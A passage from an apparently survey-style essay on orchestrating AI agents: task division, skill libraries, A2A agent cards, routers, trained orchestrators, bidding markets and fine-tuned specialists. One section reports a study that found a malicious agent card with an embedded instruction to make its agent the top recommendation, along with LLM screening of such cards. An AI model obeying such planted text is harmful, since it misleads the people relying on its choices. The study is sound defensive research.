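Division alone added an average of 2.7 points, with gains on two benchmarks and a slight loss on *OfficeBench*. On *AppWorld*, one model, Qwen3-235B, rose from 7.4 to 27.3 per cent and accounted for about two fifths of the average gain there. The strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gained no more than one point on any benchmark. It ran at a low thinking level, and newer models are stronger still, so the average gain is a poor guide to how division would affect a leading model now.

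The subtask agent also used 1.2 to 2.2 times as many tokens, depending on the model. The additional calls and retrieved skills evidently added more tokens than the shorter histories saved. To allow for this, the researchers compared success rates at equal budgets, measured by time and by the computation used on context. The undivided agent solved more tasks at the smallest budgets. From moderate budgets upward, the subtask agent solved more, and its success rate levelled off at a higher point, so the extra computation doesn't explain the whole gain.

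Stored skills from whole tasks lowered the undivided agent's score, while those from subtasks raised the subtask agent's. In the most extreme case, whole-task code skills cut GPT-OSS-120B's success rate on *AppWorld* from 27.3 to 1.0 per cent. In 69 per cent of those tasks, the agent stopped within two steps because it called a function written for an earlier task and treated the new task as complete.

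The researchers then gave the undivided agent the subtask agent's skills. Averaged over the two models they tried, it scored 9.9 points higher than with its own skills. Compared with using no skills, it scored much higher on *AppWorld* and about the same on the other two benchmarks. The subtask agent's skills were therefore better, whichever agent used them. Gemini 3.1 Pro also benefited on *AppWorld*, where subtask code skills raised the subtask agent's score from 68.3 to 77.5 per cent. On the other two benchmarks, its score changed by less than three points, rising on one and falling on the other.

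To explain when a skill transfers, Feng, Bijoy and colleagues combine two measures. Let $c_j$ be the similarity between a skill and the $j$-th of $N$ task instructions. A skill's specificity is the probability that its closest task is at least as similar to it as two randomly chosen tasks are to each other. Its abstractness is

$$\frac{\exp H(\mathrm{softmax}(c/0.1))}{N}$$

where $H$ is the entropy. This is roughly the share of tasks to which the skill is relevant. The product of the two is the skill's utility. "Read documents carefully" would be abstract but not specific, and a record of how an agent valued one particular company would be specific but not abstract. "Find the change-of-ownership clause in a licence" has a fair amount of both, so it could help with the next acquisition.

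Neither measure alone predicted success, but their product did. The subtask agent succeeded on 22.8 per cent of the tasks for which it retrieved the lowest-utility skills and 31.0 per cent of those for which it retrieved the highest. The researchers also split each library at its median utility and reran the tasks with one half at a time. The high-utility half gave higher success rates in all six comparisons, though for subtask skills the difference was only 0.9 to 2.5 points. Utility seems to matter, but much less than whether the skill came from a subtask or a whole task.

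### What an orchestrator can know about an agent

The licence check now has an input, an output and a test, but it still needs an agent. An orchestrator can consider what an agent's owner says it can do, how it has performed before, and what it is allowed to access. According to Feng, Yu and colleagues, the simplest routers use a model's size, price and stated abilities, while most use past results, such as a rating or a profile of the questions a model has answered correctly. A newly published agent has no past results, so the orchestrator has to rely more on its description.

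Access is separate from ability. Even an excellent legal agent can't do the licence check if it can't open the seller's confidential documents, so a mediocre agent with a login may be the only candidate. The orchestrator should get access information from whoever grants access, such as the administrator of the document store. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for a shared agent infrastructure, cautions that a match in a registry can't prove that an agent is authorised, or even that it has the abilities listed in its description.

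### Agent cards

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol for delegating work between agents built by different companies. Google released it in April 2025 and soon gave it to the Linux Foundation. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), the first stable version came out on 12 March 2026, and the project moved into the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August. That foundation also hosts the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data. According to *A New Chapter for A2A* (A2A Protocol, 2026), the foundation accepted A2A as a "Growth Stage" project, and more than 150 organisations back the protocol.

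In A2A, an agent's provider publishes an agent card, a structured file that describes the agent and how to contact it. Another agent, the client, can fetch the card from a fixed location on the provider's website, look it up in a registry or find it in its own settings. The A2A Project's *Agent discovery* explains that the client reads the card to determine whether the agent suits a task, how to structure a request and how to communicate securely.

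Version 1.0 requires eight fields: a name, a description, the agent's version, the network interfaces it supports, its protocol features, its default input formats, its default output formats, and a list of skills. Each skill has a name and description, and usually tags and sample requests. A licence specialist's card might list the skill "patent licence review", describe it as checking whether licences survive a change of ownership, and give "Can the university end this licence if we buy the company?" as a sample request. An orchestrator would place this text in its context, compare it with the subtask and decide whether to send the licences to that specialist.

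The card is often the only information the orchestrator has about an agent. A2A treats the remote agent as opaque, so the caller doesn't see its model, tools, memory or plan. Optional fields cover how a caller must prove its identity, but not which documents the agent can open. The data company Eon moved three specialist agents behind A2A. Its engineers report in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* that the protocol did not carry the identity of the person asking. For confidential licences, the buyer would have to add that identity itself.

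Registries collect cards so that an orchestrator doesn't need to know in advance where to look. *ARD Specification*, a proposed standard for finding agents, tools and skills, makes search the primary method, partly so that a catalogue can grow larger than a context window.

### Vague, outdated and false descriptions

Agent cards still have few users compared with backers. Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, counts only 5 of 22 AI firms as users. Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, checked 20,185 reachable hosts belonging to companies in the APIs.io catalogue in July 2026 and found cards from 65 providers. Only 10 passed every structural check, and 15 were still at a location that the protocol had abandoned a year earlier, where an up-to-date client would not look.

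The figure of 10 is probably too low. Lane marked cards down for using the field name "supportedInterfaces", but version 1.0 requires that field, so some of the cards that failed may have been the most up to date. The 15 misplaced cards are better evidence of neglect. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, a later, undated count by the same registry, lists 421 providers, of which 258 pass and 36 use the old location. Providers seem to be catching up, although the registry still marks cards down for using "supportedInterfaces".

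Correct formatting doesn't make a description useful. In *OpenSea Ships An A2A Card That Points At Real Work* (2026), Lane observes that most companies in a series of reviews publish a card with one generic skill, served by their documentation host. An orchestrator can't match a licence check to such a card. Vague cards also tend to resemble one another, and Li found in experiments that models choose much less accurately among similar descriptions.

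In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) looked for misleading text on a larger scale. They probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid cards. Two people independently labelled each card and agreed on 96.8 per cent. After discussing the rest, they judged 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card, for an agent that analyses cryptocurrencies, claimed 94.7 per cent accuracy and included an instruction to make the agent the top recommendation.

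About 9 per cent of the cards raised concerns. The labellers read the cards but didn't run the agents, so this figure doesn't measure how many agents fail to do what their cards promise. An incompetent agent may have a benign card, and boastful marketing may make a good agent's card look suspicious. Lane's counts don't measure this either, since they cover only format and location.

Automated screening of the text works to a degree. When Guirao Aguilera and colleagues asked nine language models to judge the 310 cards, GPT-5.5 flagged 89.3 per cent of the 28 doubtful cards and 5 per cent of the benign ones. Because benign cards are far more common, they made up more than a third of the cards it flagged. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged every doubtful card but also 45.7 per cent of the benign ones, which would exclude nearly half of the honest candidates.

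Providers can sign their cards cryptographically. A valid signature shows who published a card and that nobody has altered it since, but the publisher may still have exaggerated what the agent can do. *Beyond DNS* (2025) proposes descriptions that can include claims audited and signed by third parties, and callers can check whether those claims have been revoked. Audited claims are stronger evidence if the auditor tested the agent on work like the caller's.

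Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, argues that the present system rewards exaggeration. Suppose agent $i$ does a kind of task correctly with probability $r_i$. The card shows only whether the provider lists the skill, so a caller can't tell an agent with $r_i = 0.95$ from one with $r_i = 0.60$ and trusts both equally. The better provider has paid for testing and a stronger model but gets no more work, so it has a reason to stop paying, and average quality falls. The title refers to the economist George Akerlof's analysis of markets in which buyers can't judge quality.

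A card can also become outdated. If a provider replaces the model behind the legal agent with a cheaper one, $r_i$ may drop suddenly while the skill description stays the same. Mittal proposes that cards state a success rate, the test used to measure it, the conditions in which accuracy falls, the model version and an expiry date. For example, an entry might state a success rate of 91 per cent on a named benchmark, note that accuracy is lower beyond 8,000 tokens, and be valid for 30 days.

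Mittal's argument is theoretical and includes no new measurements. It applies best to one-off dealings between strangers. A company that sends licences to the same agent every week can keep its own record of the agent's mistakes, but only if somebody notices them, and mistakes in a fluent legal summary are easy to miss.

A caller can also test an agent on tasks with known answers before trusting it, as Mittal suggests, but a short test doesn't reliably separate good agents from mediocre ones. Suppose the buyer tries the legal agent on 20 old licences and requires 18 correct answers. An agent that is right 80 per cent of the time passes about one time in five, and one that is right 91 per cent of the time fails about one time in four. With 100 licences and a pass mark of 90, the weaker agent passes less than 1 per cent of the time, but few buyers have 100 licences with answers they already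 trust.

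## Choosing an agent for each part

Several agents may seem able to do the licence check. A router can choose among them by applying fixed rules, comparing texts, asking a language model, learning from earlier results or holding an auction. All of these methods make mistakes, and the orchestrator could instead leave the work with a generalist, so routing is worthwhile only if the mistakes are rare enough.

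### How accurate a router has to be

Let $g$ be the generalist's success rate on a part, $s$ the right specialist's and $w$ a wrong specialist's. A router that picks the right specialist with probability $q$, and a wrong one otherwise, succeeds at the rate

$$qs + (1-q)w = w + q(s-w)$$

Setting this equal to $g$ gives the accuracy at which routing breaks even:

$$q = \frac{g-w}{s-w}$$

If the generalist succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the right specialist 90 per cent and a wrong one 50 per cent, the router's break-even accuracy is $0.30/0.40 = 0.75$. A router that is right 90 per cent of the time raises the success rate to 86 per cent, while one that is right 60 per cent of the time lowers it to 74 per cent.

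The break-even accuracy depends heavily on what happens when the router picks the wrong specialist. If the specialists are copies of the generalist with different prompts, a licence check sent to the wrong one still reaches an agent that can read contracts. With $w$ at 0.75, the break-even accuracy is only one third. But if the wrong specialist can't open the documents at all, $w$ is zero and the router has to be right 89 per cent of the time. The break-even accuracy also rises when the right specialist is barely better than the generalist, reaching 94 per cent with $s$ at 0.82 and $w$ at 0.50.

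A router that can fall back on the generalist doesn't need to be this accurate overall. It can send a part to a specialist only when its confidence in that choice is above 75 per cent. This works only if its confidence is accurate, so that choices made with 80 per cent confidence are right about 80 per cent of the time. Few evaluations test anything like this, but *AgentGate* (2026) scores a router on whether it escalates the right requests as well as on which agent it picks. Its benchmark contains 3,200 requests for services such as food delivery and flight booking, where the available agents partly overlap.

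### Rules, classifiers and similar texts

The simplest router is a list of rules, such as sending contracts to the legal agent and spreadsheets to the valuation agent. Rules take almost no compute to run and anyone can inspect them, but they fail on cases their author didn't foresee, such as a spreadsheet of royalty payments.

A router can also derive its rules from records of earlier runs, like the one tested in *EnterpriseBench* (2026), a benchmark of business reasoning. Each rule uses features of a question, such as its difficulty and whether it contains a table or code, to pick one of several general methods. This router did modestly better than always using one method. But the benchmark supplies labels for each question's difficulty and the ability it needs, which nobody would attach to a real licence check.

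A classifier is a small model that learns the routing rule from labelled examples. It takes in the text of a request and gives a score for each candidate. Somebody has to decide which candidate is right for each example. *Learning Agent Routing From Early Experience* (2026), which covers the choice between a plain language model and an agent, picks whichever one answers correctly, or the faster one if both do. If both fail, the label is "agent", because an agent has a better chance of recovering over several steps. That convention is reasonable, but it counts a router as correct even when it sends a question to an agent that gets it wrong, so routing accuracy alone doesn't show how often requests are answered correctly.

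Other routers compare texts by turning each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The router can then pick the agent whose description is closest to the subtask. Or it can find the most similar past requests and pick the agent that did best on them, which relies on results instead of the provider's claims.

Feng, Yu and colleagues compared routers of these kinds on the same questions with the same 18 open-weight models. When only quality counted, always using the largest model averaged 38.7 across text, memory, vision and time-series questions, while a nearest-neighbour router averaged 41.3 and the best learned router 45.5. No router was best at everything; RouterDC, for example, beat the largest model on general text questions (80.6 to 70.3) but did worse on a set of geometry problems (16.4 to 37.7). RouterDC also fell from first to tenth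 of eleven on the text questions when cost counted heavily.

The researchers then used the routers in small agent teams to choose a model for each role. Six of the seven learned routers beat a team that always used the largest model, and the best averaged 76.5, compared with 71.5 for that team. GraphRouter, which had the highest average on single questions, scored only 69.2. The routers had been trained on ordinary questions, which are quite different from prompts that tell an agent to plan or check work. A buyer who wants to route the parts of a memo should therefore test the router on parts of memos.

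Choosing an agent involves more than choosing a model, because much of an agent's ability comes from its harness, the software that supplies its tools and prompts and runs its loop. *HM-ROUTER* (2026) describes a router that chooses a model and a harness together, from 293 combinations of 73 models and 25 harnesses. The paper measures accuracy as a share of what a perfect router could achieve with the same options. On this scale, its router scored 7.3 points higher than the strongest learned alternative and 8.4 points higher than a router that treated each combination as an indivisible option.

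Comparing texts fails when an agent's topic matches but its ability doesn't. The description of an agent that collects news about drug licensing may match the licence check more closely than a good contract reader's does. *SLMs as Multi-Agent Routers* (2026) addresses this by training a small language model with two rewards, one for choosing agents that fit the request and one for choosing agents that return relevant results. The trained router can detect when a specialist on the right topic is returning poor material, and redirect the request. The penalty for choosing a wrong specialist is also larger than the reward for choosing a right one, which discourages the router from calling every agent that might be useful.

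### Asking a language model to choose

An orchestrator is usually a language model, so the easiest method is to list the agents in its prompt and ask it to pick one. In a typical prompt from *ACE-Router* (2026), the model must judge the agents by their descriptions and input formats, assume no abilities that the descriptions don't mention, and return a single name. This method needs no training, and a new agent becomes available as soon as somebody writes its description. But the choice depends on the quality of the descriptions, and it gets worse as the number of similar options grows. Li fitted a curve to GPT-4o-mini's accuracy in choosing among skills, and it falls below the 75 per cent in the example above at about 45 options.

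Models also have habits in choosing agents that no description corrects. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Each model worked first with a search engine and a code interpreter, then with the option of also calling other models, including GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and specialists in maths and coding. With this option, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 4.7 to 30.6 per cent, mostly because it relied heavily on GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.1's score rose from 19.8 to 34.6 per cent. GPT-5's score fell from 35.1 to 21.2 per cent because it passed most of the work to the weaker GPT-5-mini. None of the models that received only a prompt scored higher than GPT-5 did with just the search engine and code interpreter.

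Those models date from 2025, and newer ones may delegate better, but a newer small model also did badly at routing by difficulty in *RSI-Router* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Before each step, Qwen3.5-9B had to judge how hard the step would be and choose between itself and a larger model. On all five benchmarks, the average result was worse than with a random choice. The same model routed well when it only had to name the kind of work coming next and a preset table assigned that work to a model. Evidently it could recognise a kind of work, such as a licence check, more easily than it could predict whether that work would go wrong.

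### Training an orchestrator on results

A prompted orchestrator can also be expensive, since every choice takes another call to a large model. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) replaces such a model with a trained policy in a 21-agent system that builds and repairs formal plans. The policy learns from runs that ended in a valid plan, with each choice of agent treated as correct for the situation at that moment. This produces many examples with little effort, but a run can succeed despite a wasteful choice, and the policy then learns to repeat it.

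Reinforcement learning avoids copying past choices. The orchestrator tries different ones, and training makes those that earn a higher reward more likely. Su and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in this way. In their system a run earns nothing unless it solves the task. A solved run earns

$$R = \sum_k p_k m_k$$

where the $m_k$ measure correctness, cost, speed and the use of each tool, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1 within a batch of runs, and the $p_k$ are the user's weights. A buyer who cares about confidentiality could give a high weight to searching local files instead of the web. The researchers also changed the available tools and their prices from task to task, so that the orchestrator couldn't just memorise one set. To describe each model, they ran it on ten sample tasks and had another model write the description from the results, which avoids the problem of providers who exaggerate.

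The trained orchestrator scored 37.1 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, two percentage points more than GPT-5 with ordinary tools. It cost an average of 9.2 cents per question across this exam and a second benchmark, compared with 30.2 cents for GPT-5. The saving is much more impressive than the gain in accuracy. With a set of models it had never called in training, the orchestrator still beat every prompted orchestrator, but its score fell to 22.0 per cent, presumably because the new set didn't include GPT-5 and good routing can't make up for the lack of a strong agent.

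*E³-Orch* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trains an orchestrator that also divides the task. The orchestrator proposes a milestone, such as establishing which licences survive the sale. It then plans the subtasks for that milestone and assigns each to an agent, using profiles that list the agents' abilities, costs and tools. Independent subtasks run in parallel, and the orchestrator sets the next milestone once it has the results.

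A run involves so many decisions that it is hard to tell which one caused a failure. The researchers therefore return to a decision, keep everything that happened before it, try an alternative and let the run continue from there. Comparing these branches, which share the same history, isolates the effect of the decision much better than comparing whole runs. The reward also depends on how many branches support a result. A decision followed by one success in one attempt receives 0.83, while one followed by four successes in four attempts receives 0.996. A plain average would give both 1. Replacing the reward with that average lowered scores by 1.7 to 3.3 points, and using separate runs instead of branches lowered them by 3.5 to 4.2.

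The orchestrator had the best score on all seven benchmarks, by 0.7 to 3.8 points, though the agents it called ran on Qwen2.5-7B or GPT-5-mini, both well behind current models. During training, the cheaper agent's share of calls rose from 59 to 75 per cent on maths problems but fell from 55 to 32 per cent on simulated household tasks, so the orchestrator did not simply learn to prefer the stronger agent. Performance improved when Liu, Luo and colleagues added a third agent and, separately, when they added a further detail to every profile. MasRouter, an earlier learned router, lost 7.8 to 9.0 points after the same changes. This matters because an orchestrator that has to be retrained whenever a company adds an agent would rarely be up to date.

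Training has covered some of an orchestrator's decisions much better than others. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of work up to May 2026, distinguishes decisions about when to create an agent, which agent gets the work, how agents communicate, how to combine their results and when to stop. None of the methods it covers explicitly trains the decision to stop. The orchestrator from Liu, Luo and colleagues decides when to stop, but its training targets milestones and plans, so it learns to stop only indirectly.

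### A handbook of success rates

Reinforcement learning is expensive, and it can produce a router that sends nearly every call to the same model. Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026) call this "routing collapse" in *SkillOrchestra*. They found that Router-R1, trained on 14,000 examples, sent 98 per cent of its calls to one large model out of six. The orchestrator from Su and colleagues sent 99.7 per cent of its searches to GPT-5-mini and 97.9 per cent of its final answers to GPT-5. Su and colleagues describe its calls as balanced, which may be true across all types of call combined, but it relied almost entirely on one model for each of these two types.

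SkillOrchestra stores what it learns in a written handbook instead of in the orchestrator's weights. The handbook has notes on when to search, when to write code and when to answer. It also lists skills, with a description of each and signs that a task needs it. Every agent, meaning a model and the tools it may use, has a profile in the handbook. The profile gives the agent's estimated success rate for each skill, its typical cost, its known failures, limits on its use, and a short summary of its strengths and weaknesses.

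To build the handbook, Wang and colleagues have different agents attempt the same question. When one succeeds and another fails, a language model compares the two runs and identifies the ability that explains the difference, which becomes a new skill. The system then counts each agent's successes and failures on every skill. If an agent's results on one skill vary widely, it may be two skills, so a language model evaluates whether to split it. If all agents perform about equally on two skills, the model evaluates whether to merge them. Finally, the system tests different versions of the handbook with the orchestrator that will use it, because a weak orchestrator may be unable to distinguish very specific skills.

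For each step, the orchestrator identifies the skills needed and gives each a weight $v_k$, with the weights adding up to 1. The score of agent $A$ is

$$\text{score}(A) = \sum_k v_k\,\frac{\alpha_{A,k}}{\alpha_{A,k}+\beta_{A,k}} - \lambda c_A$$

and the agent with the highest score gets the work. Here $\alpha_{A,k}$ and $\beta_{A,k}$ are the agent's successes and failures on skill $k$ (plus any starting values), $c_A$ is its cost, and $\lambda$ sets how much a dollar counts against success.

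Suppose the licence check needs two skills: finding clauses about a change of ownership, weighted 0.7, and reading royalty schedules, weighted 0.3. Let $\lambda$ be 0.02 per dollar. All numbers in this example are invented.

| Agent (invented figures) | Ownership clauses | Royalty schedules | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence specialist | 0.95 | 0.80 | $6.00 | 0.785 |
| Generalist | 0.80 | 0.80 | $2.00 | 0.760 |
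| Small cheap model | 0.60 | 0.70 | $0.20 | 0.626 |

The specialist's weighted success rate is $0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.80 = 0.905$. Subtracting $0.02 \times 6 = 0.12$ for cost leaves 0.785, narrowly ahead of the generalist. If $\lambda$ were 0.03, the generalist would win by 0.740 to 0.725. The specialist adds 10.5 percentage points of success for an extra $4, or about 38 cents per point. A company about to spend millions on a drug should readily pay that, so $\lambda$ should be close to zero for this memo. For a service that answers thousands of low-stakes questions a day, a higher $\lambda$ makes sense.

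The rule works poorly when a part needs all of its skills. An agent that always finds the ownership clauses but can't read a royalty schedule would have a weighted success rate of 0.70, even though it would never complete the check. Multiplying the success rates would be safer in such cases.

Small samples are a more common problem. A short record, like the trial on 20 old licences, can make a mediocre specialist look good, and some of the real success rates are based on only a few results. For example, one Llama model had solved 3 of 20 maths questions but was given a score of 100 per cent on one kind of number-theory problem, which must be based on at most three successes.

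The orchestrator is a language model that reads the handbook, but it doesn't always choose the agent with the best record. In an example from Wang and colleagues, it had to count the solutions of an equation. It first called Mixtral-8x22B, which had the best record on the skills the orchestrator had identified, but Mixtral answered that there were infinitely many solutions. The orchestrator then called Llama-3.1-70B as the more capable model, although the handbook gave it a worse overall record, and received the correct answer of seven.

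SkillOrchestra still performed well. On seven sets of factual questions, it answered 47.4 per cent correctly, compared with 41.6 per cent for Router-R1, and spent about a quarter less. It had learned from fewer than 50 questions per set. On FRAMES, which tests finding and combining facts, it used the same models and tools as Su and colleagues' orchestrator. The table compares it with that orchestrator and with large models given only a prompt.

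| Orchestrator | Accuracy on FRAMES | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| SkillOrchestra (Qwen3-8B with handbook) | 84.3% | $73 |
| Su and colleagues' trained orchestrator | 76.3% | $93 |
| GPT-5 | 74.6% | $120 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.9% | $758 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.9% | $1,729 |

In a test on 100 of these tasks, removing the handbook lowered accuracy from 85 to 71 per cent and made the system about thirteen times as expensive. The handbook also helped orchestrators that had not been used to build it. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on three sets of factual questions rose from 35.7 to 60.0 per cent with the handbook.

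SkillOrchestra itself sent every search on FRAMES to Qwen3-32B, which was the cheapest model and good enough for the job. Sending all the work of one kind to one model is a fault only when another model would do it better, or as well for less money. Routing collapse may even be a sign that the available models differ too little in skill for routing to matter.

### Routing between a large model and a small one

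Li, Zhang and colleagues use only two models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Their system runs a loop with four stages, six times over, directed by the coding agent Codex:

1. Codex studies earlier runs and sorts their steps into recurring subtasks, with rules for recognising each one.
2. It proposes four different assignments of the subtasks to the two models, and the system tries them all.
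3. It compares these runs with runs in which DeepSeek did everything, looks for mistakes and wasted actions, and writes short instructions for a particular model on a particular subtask.
4. The system keeps every router that no other router beats on both performance and cost. It saves the rest as examples of what to avoid.

When the finished router is in use, Qwen names the next subtask based on the last three steps. The router then calls the model assigned to that subtask, with the matching instructions. In a software repair, for example, DeepSeek may find and fix the faulty code, and Qwen may check the fix.

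The five benchmarks cover household tasks in a text game (ALFWorld), simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld), online shopping (WebShop), software repair (SWE-bench Verified) and work in a computer terminal (Terminal-Bench 2.0). Scores are percentages, except WebShop's, which are points out of 100.

| Benchmark | Test tasks | Qwen alone | DeepSeek alone | Routed | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
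| ALFWorld | 64 | 65.6 | 90.6 | 98.4 | −75% |
| ScienceWorld | 64 | 14.6 | 34.4 | 35.9 | −82% |
| WebShop | 64 | 48 | 59 | 61 | −75% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 32 | 62.5 | 83.3 | 84.4 | −8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 25 | 5.3 | 40.0 | 46.7 | −18% |

Routing matched or beat DeepSeek alone on every benchmark and cut the cost by an average of 51.7 per cent. The savings were much smaller on the two benchmarks closest to professional work, at 8 and 18 per cent, than in the simulated environments. The test sets are also small. Each task had three attempts, and the gain on SWE-bench Verified amounts to one extra success in 96 attempts. For each method, the researchers report the cheapest version that did at least as well as DeepSeek alone, apparently judged on the test tasks themselves. If so, the reported results were selected partly for matching DeepSeek. The cost figures assume that Qwen costs a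 thirtieth as much per token as DeepSeek, which is roughly in line with the researchers' measurements of computing time.

These costs cover only the use of the finished router. Building one for ALFWorld takes about 6,100 task runs, because the system tries 24 candidates on each of 128 tasks, once before writing instructions and once after. If those runs cost about as much as runs of the finished router, a user would need about 2,000 more tasks to recover the expense, even without counting the cost of Codex. Building a router therefore suits a company that does the same kind of work every day, but not one-off tasks such as writing a single memo.

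The routed systems also had written instructions, which DeepSeek alone did not. When Li, Zhang and colleagues removed the instructions and kept the assignments, scores fell by 12.4 points on ALFWorld, 11.5 on ScienceWorld and 7.4 on WebShop. If the routers in the table lost that much, all three would score below DeepSeek alone. The experiment doesn't show how DeepSeek would have done with its own instructions. On the other two benchmarks, removing the instructions raised scores by about ten points but also raised costs by a third of DeepSeek's cost.

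Several routers that choose one model for a whole task sent everything to DeepSeek. GraphRouter's scores and costs equalled those of DeepSeek alone on all five benchmarks, and Avengers-Pro's did on three. When the researchers gave cost more weight, some of these routers switched abruptly to sending everything to Qwen. Sending everything to one model can be the right policy for a whole-task router. Qwen completed only 5 per cent of the terminal tasks, so it could take over few of them from DeepSeek. Qwen became useful on those tasks only once the router could give it parts of a task.

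Both models are generalists, and the subtasks are stages of work such as finding code or checking a fix. The experiment is therefore evidence for routing by cost and capability, but has little bearing on whether a legal specialist should read the licences. The same is true of most of the routers above, although some of their pools include models trained for maths or coding.

### Letting the agents bid

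In Smith's contract net from 1980, processors bid for tasks by describing what they could offer. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) revives the idea with language models that bid money. All the agents use the same model, but each has its own prompts and, in some experiments, its own tools. At each step, every agent decides whether the current situation calls for it, and the highest bidder among those that answer yes acts. That agent pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and collects any reward its action produces.

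Suppose a trial reader bids 3, a pricing agent bids 5, a memo writer bids 6, and a good memo earns 10. The trial reader pays 3 to the system and receives 5 from the pricing agent, for a profit of 2. The pricing agent receives 6 from the writer, for a profit of 1, and the writer receives 10 for the memo, for a profit of 4. Each agent profits if it leaves work that the next agents can earn from, so credit for the final result is passed back from each agent to the one before it, without anyone working out who deserves it.

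Agents also pay rent, and the system replaces those that run out of money with corrected versions. It creates other new agents by slightly changing the prompts of the richest ones. The system sets each agent's bid permanently, and it sets each newcomer's bid slightly above those of the agents it first competes with, which guarantees the newcomer one chance to act.

On a benchmark of questions about company filings, where each specialist had only one of four tools, the population's score rose from 45 to 60 per cent over 30 training tasks. A single agent with all the tools scored 45 per cent, and a self-improving system of complete agents scored 50. Further experiments suggest that most of the gain came from rewriting prompts and a smaller part from the auction. The full system averaged 52.5 per cent over several runs, compared with 48.0 without auctions and 26.0 without the corrected replacements.

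On maths, Qi and colleagues' population of Llama-3.1-8B agents averaged 43.9 per cent, well below the complete model's 51.9, although the agents had to work with much shorter outputs. The reported lead over the complete model comes from the population's best run, which reached 57.0 per cent.

To test whether a market like this would end with one capable agent doing everything, the researchers added a generalist with all four tools to the finance population. Its line grew briefly around the eleventh and twelfth tasks, then shrank to a single agent, while the lines specialised in company filings and web search grew to between five and eight agents each. The researchers attribute this to how the prompts changed. The filings specialist's prompt accumulated precise rules about its frequent mistakes, such as using the wrong fiscal period or confusing a company's total with the figure for one division.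 The generalist's prompt had to cover every kind of mistake, so it filled with broad advice to be careful, cross-check sources and verify numbers.

That explanation is plausible, but the bidding rules may also have held the generalist back. When a new specialist first competes against the generalist, it is given a higher bid, and since bids never change, it will outbid the generalist whenever the two compete. Bad specialists eventually go bankrupt, but a profitable one stays ahead even if the generalist is better. The experiment shows that having every tool doesn't guarantee winning the work in this market, but it would be stronger evidence for specialisation if the generalist could raise its bid.

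The fixed bids also limit the auction after training. Payments stop and the bids become a fixed order of priority, so the choice for a given licence depends mainly on which agents answer yes. Every agent has to answer at every step, so a population of 14 must make 14 small decisions before any agent starts work.

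## How specialists are made and when they beat a generalist model

Routing helps only if the right specialist does its part better than the generalist would. The break-even calculation for routers assumed this, with success rates of 90 per cent for the specialist and 80 per cent for the generalist. Whether a real specialist has such a lead depends on what its builders changed (the weights, the instructions, or the tools and access) and on which generalist it is compared with. A specialist can beat the general model it was made from and still lose to a larger general model that anyone can rent.

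### Training a specialist

Developers fine-tune a general model by training it further on one kind of work, which changes its weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked answers, while reinforcement learning rewards the model's own successful attempts. Either way, the specialist's weights are the general model's weights $\theta_0$ plus a change $\Delta$.

Full fine-tuning can alter every weight, so a company with five specialists has to store five complete models. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs less storage because it keeps the original weights fixed and learns the change to each weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 16, the change takes about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. However, two thin matrices can't express every possible change, and LoRA often learns less than full fine-tuning.

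Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Weaving*, try to combine the advantages of both with a system called SkillWeave. It trains a full copy of a model for each field, then compresses what the copy has learned into a small swappable module called a skillpack. To produce training data for mathematics, for example, the base model answers sample questions and a program checks each final number. For coding questions, the code has to pass tests. Training then makes the model favour answers like those that passed over answers like those that failed.

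This gives a change $\Delta_k$ for each field $k$. The system merges what the changes have in common into the shared model, subtracts that part from each $\Delta_k$, and compresses the remainder into two thin matrices of low-precision numbers, $A_k$ and $B_k$. When a question arrives, one module adds its output to that of the shared model. At a layer with input $X$ and shared weights $W$, the result is

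$$XW + XA_kB_k$$

A small classifier can choose the module. It was right at least 99.8 per cent of the time on four fields that are easy to tell apart, and using its choices instead of the correct labels changed no test score by more than 0.2 points.

The table compares SkillWeave with two generalists trained on the same data. One learned all four fields mixed together, and the other learned them in turn, starting with maths and ending with reasoning. The last column averages all eight tests in the comparison.

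| | Maths (MATH) | Coding (HumanEval) | Dialogue (AlpacaEval 2) | Reasoning (BBH) | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3.1-8B | 51.9 | 69.5 | 28.3 | 65.8 | 66.7 |
| Fields mixed together | 53.7 | 70.7 | 37.9 | 67.3 | 69.2 |
| Fields in turn | 52.1 | 69.4 | 39.2 | 76.3 | 70.7 |
| SkillWeave | 62.5 | 75.0 | 52.8 | 76.2 | 75.4 |

The model trained on the fields one after another matched SkillWeave on reasoning, the last field, but was barely better than the original model at maths, the first. Later training had apparently overwritten the earlier gains. Training on all the fields together avoids that problem, but it produced only small gains in most of them. The fields seem to have required partly conflicting changes to the same weights. The cosine similarity between the changes was 0.29, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

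SkillWeave uses more memory than the two generalists, with about 10 billion parameters instead of 8 billion, but the extra parameters alone don't explain its lead. When the researchers trained the modules with LoRA at the same total size, the maths score fell to 49.3, below the original model's score.

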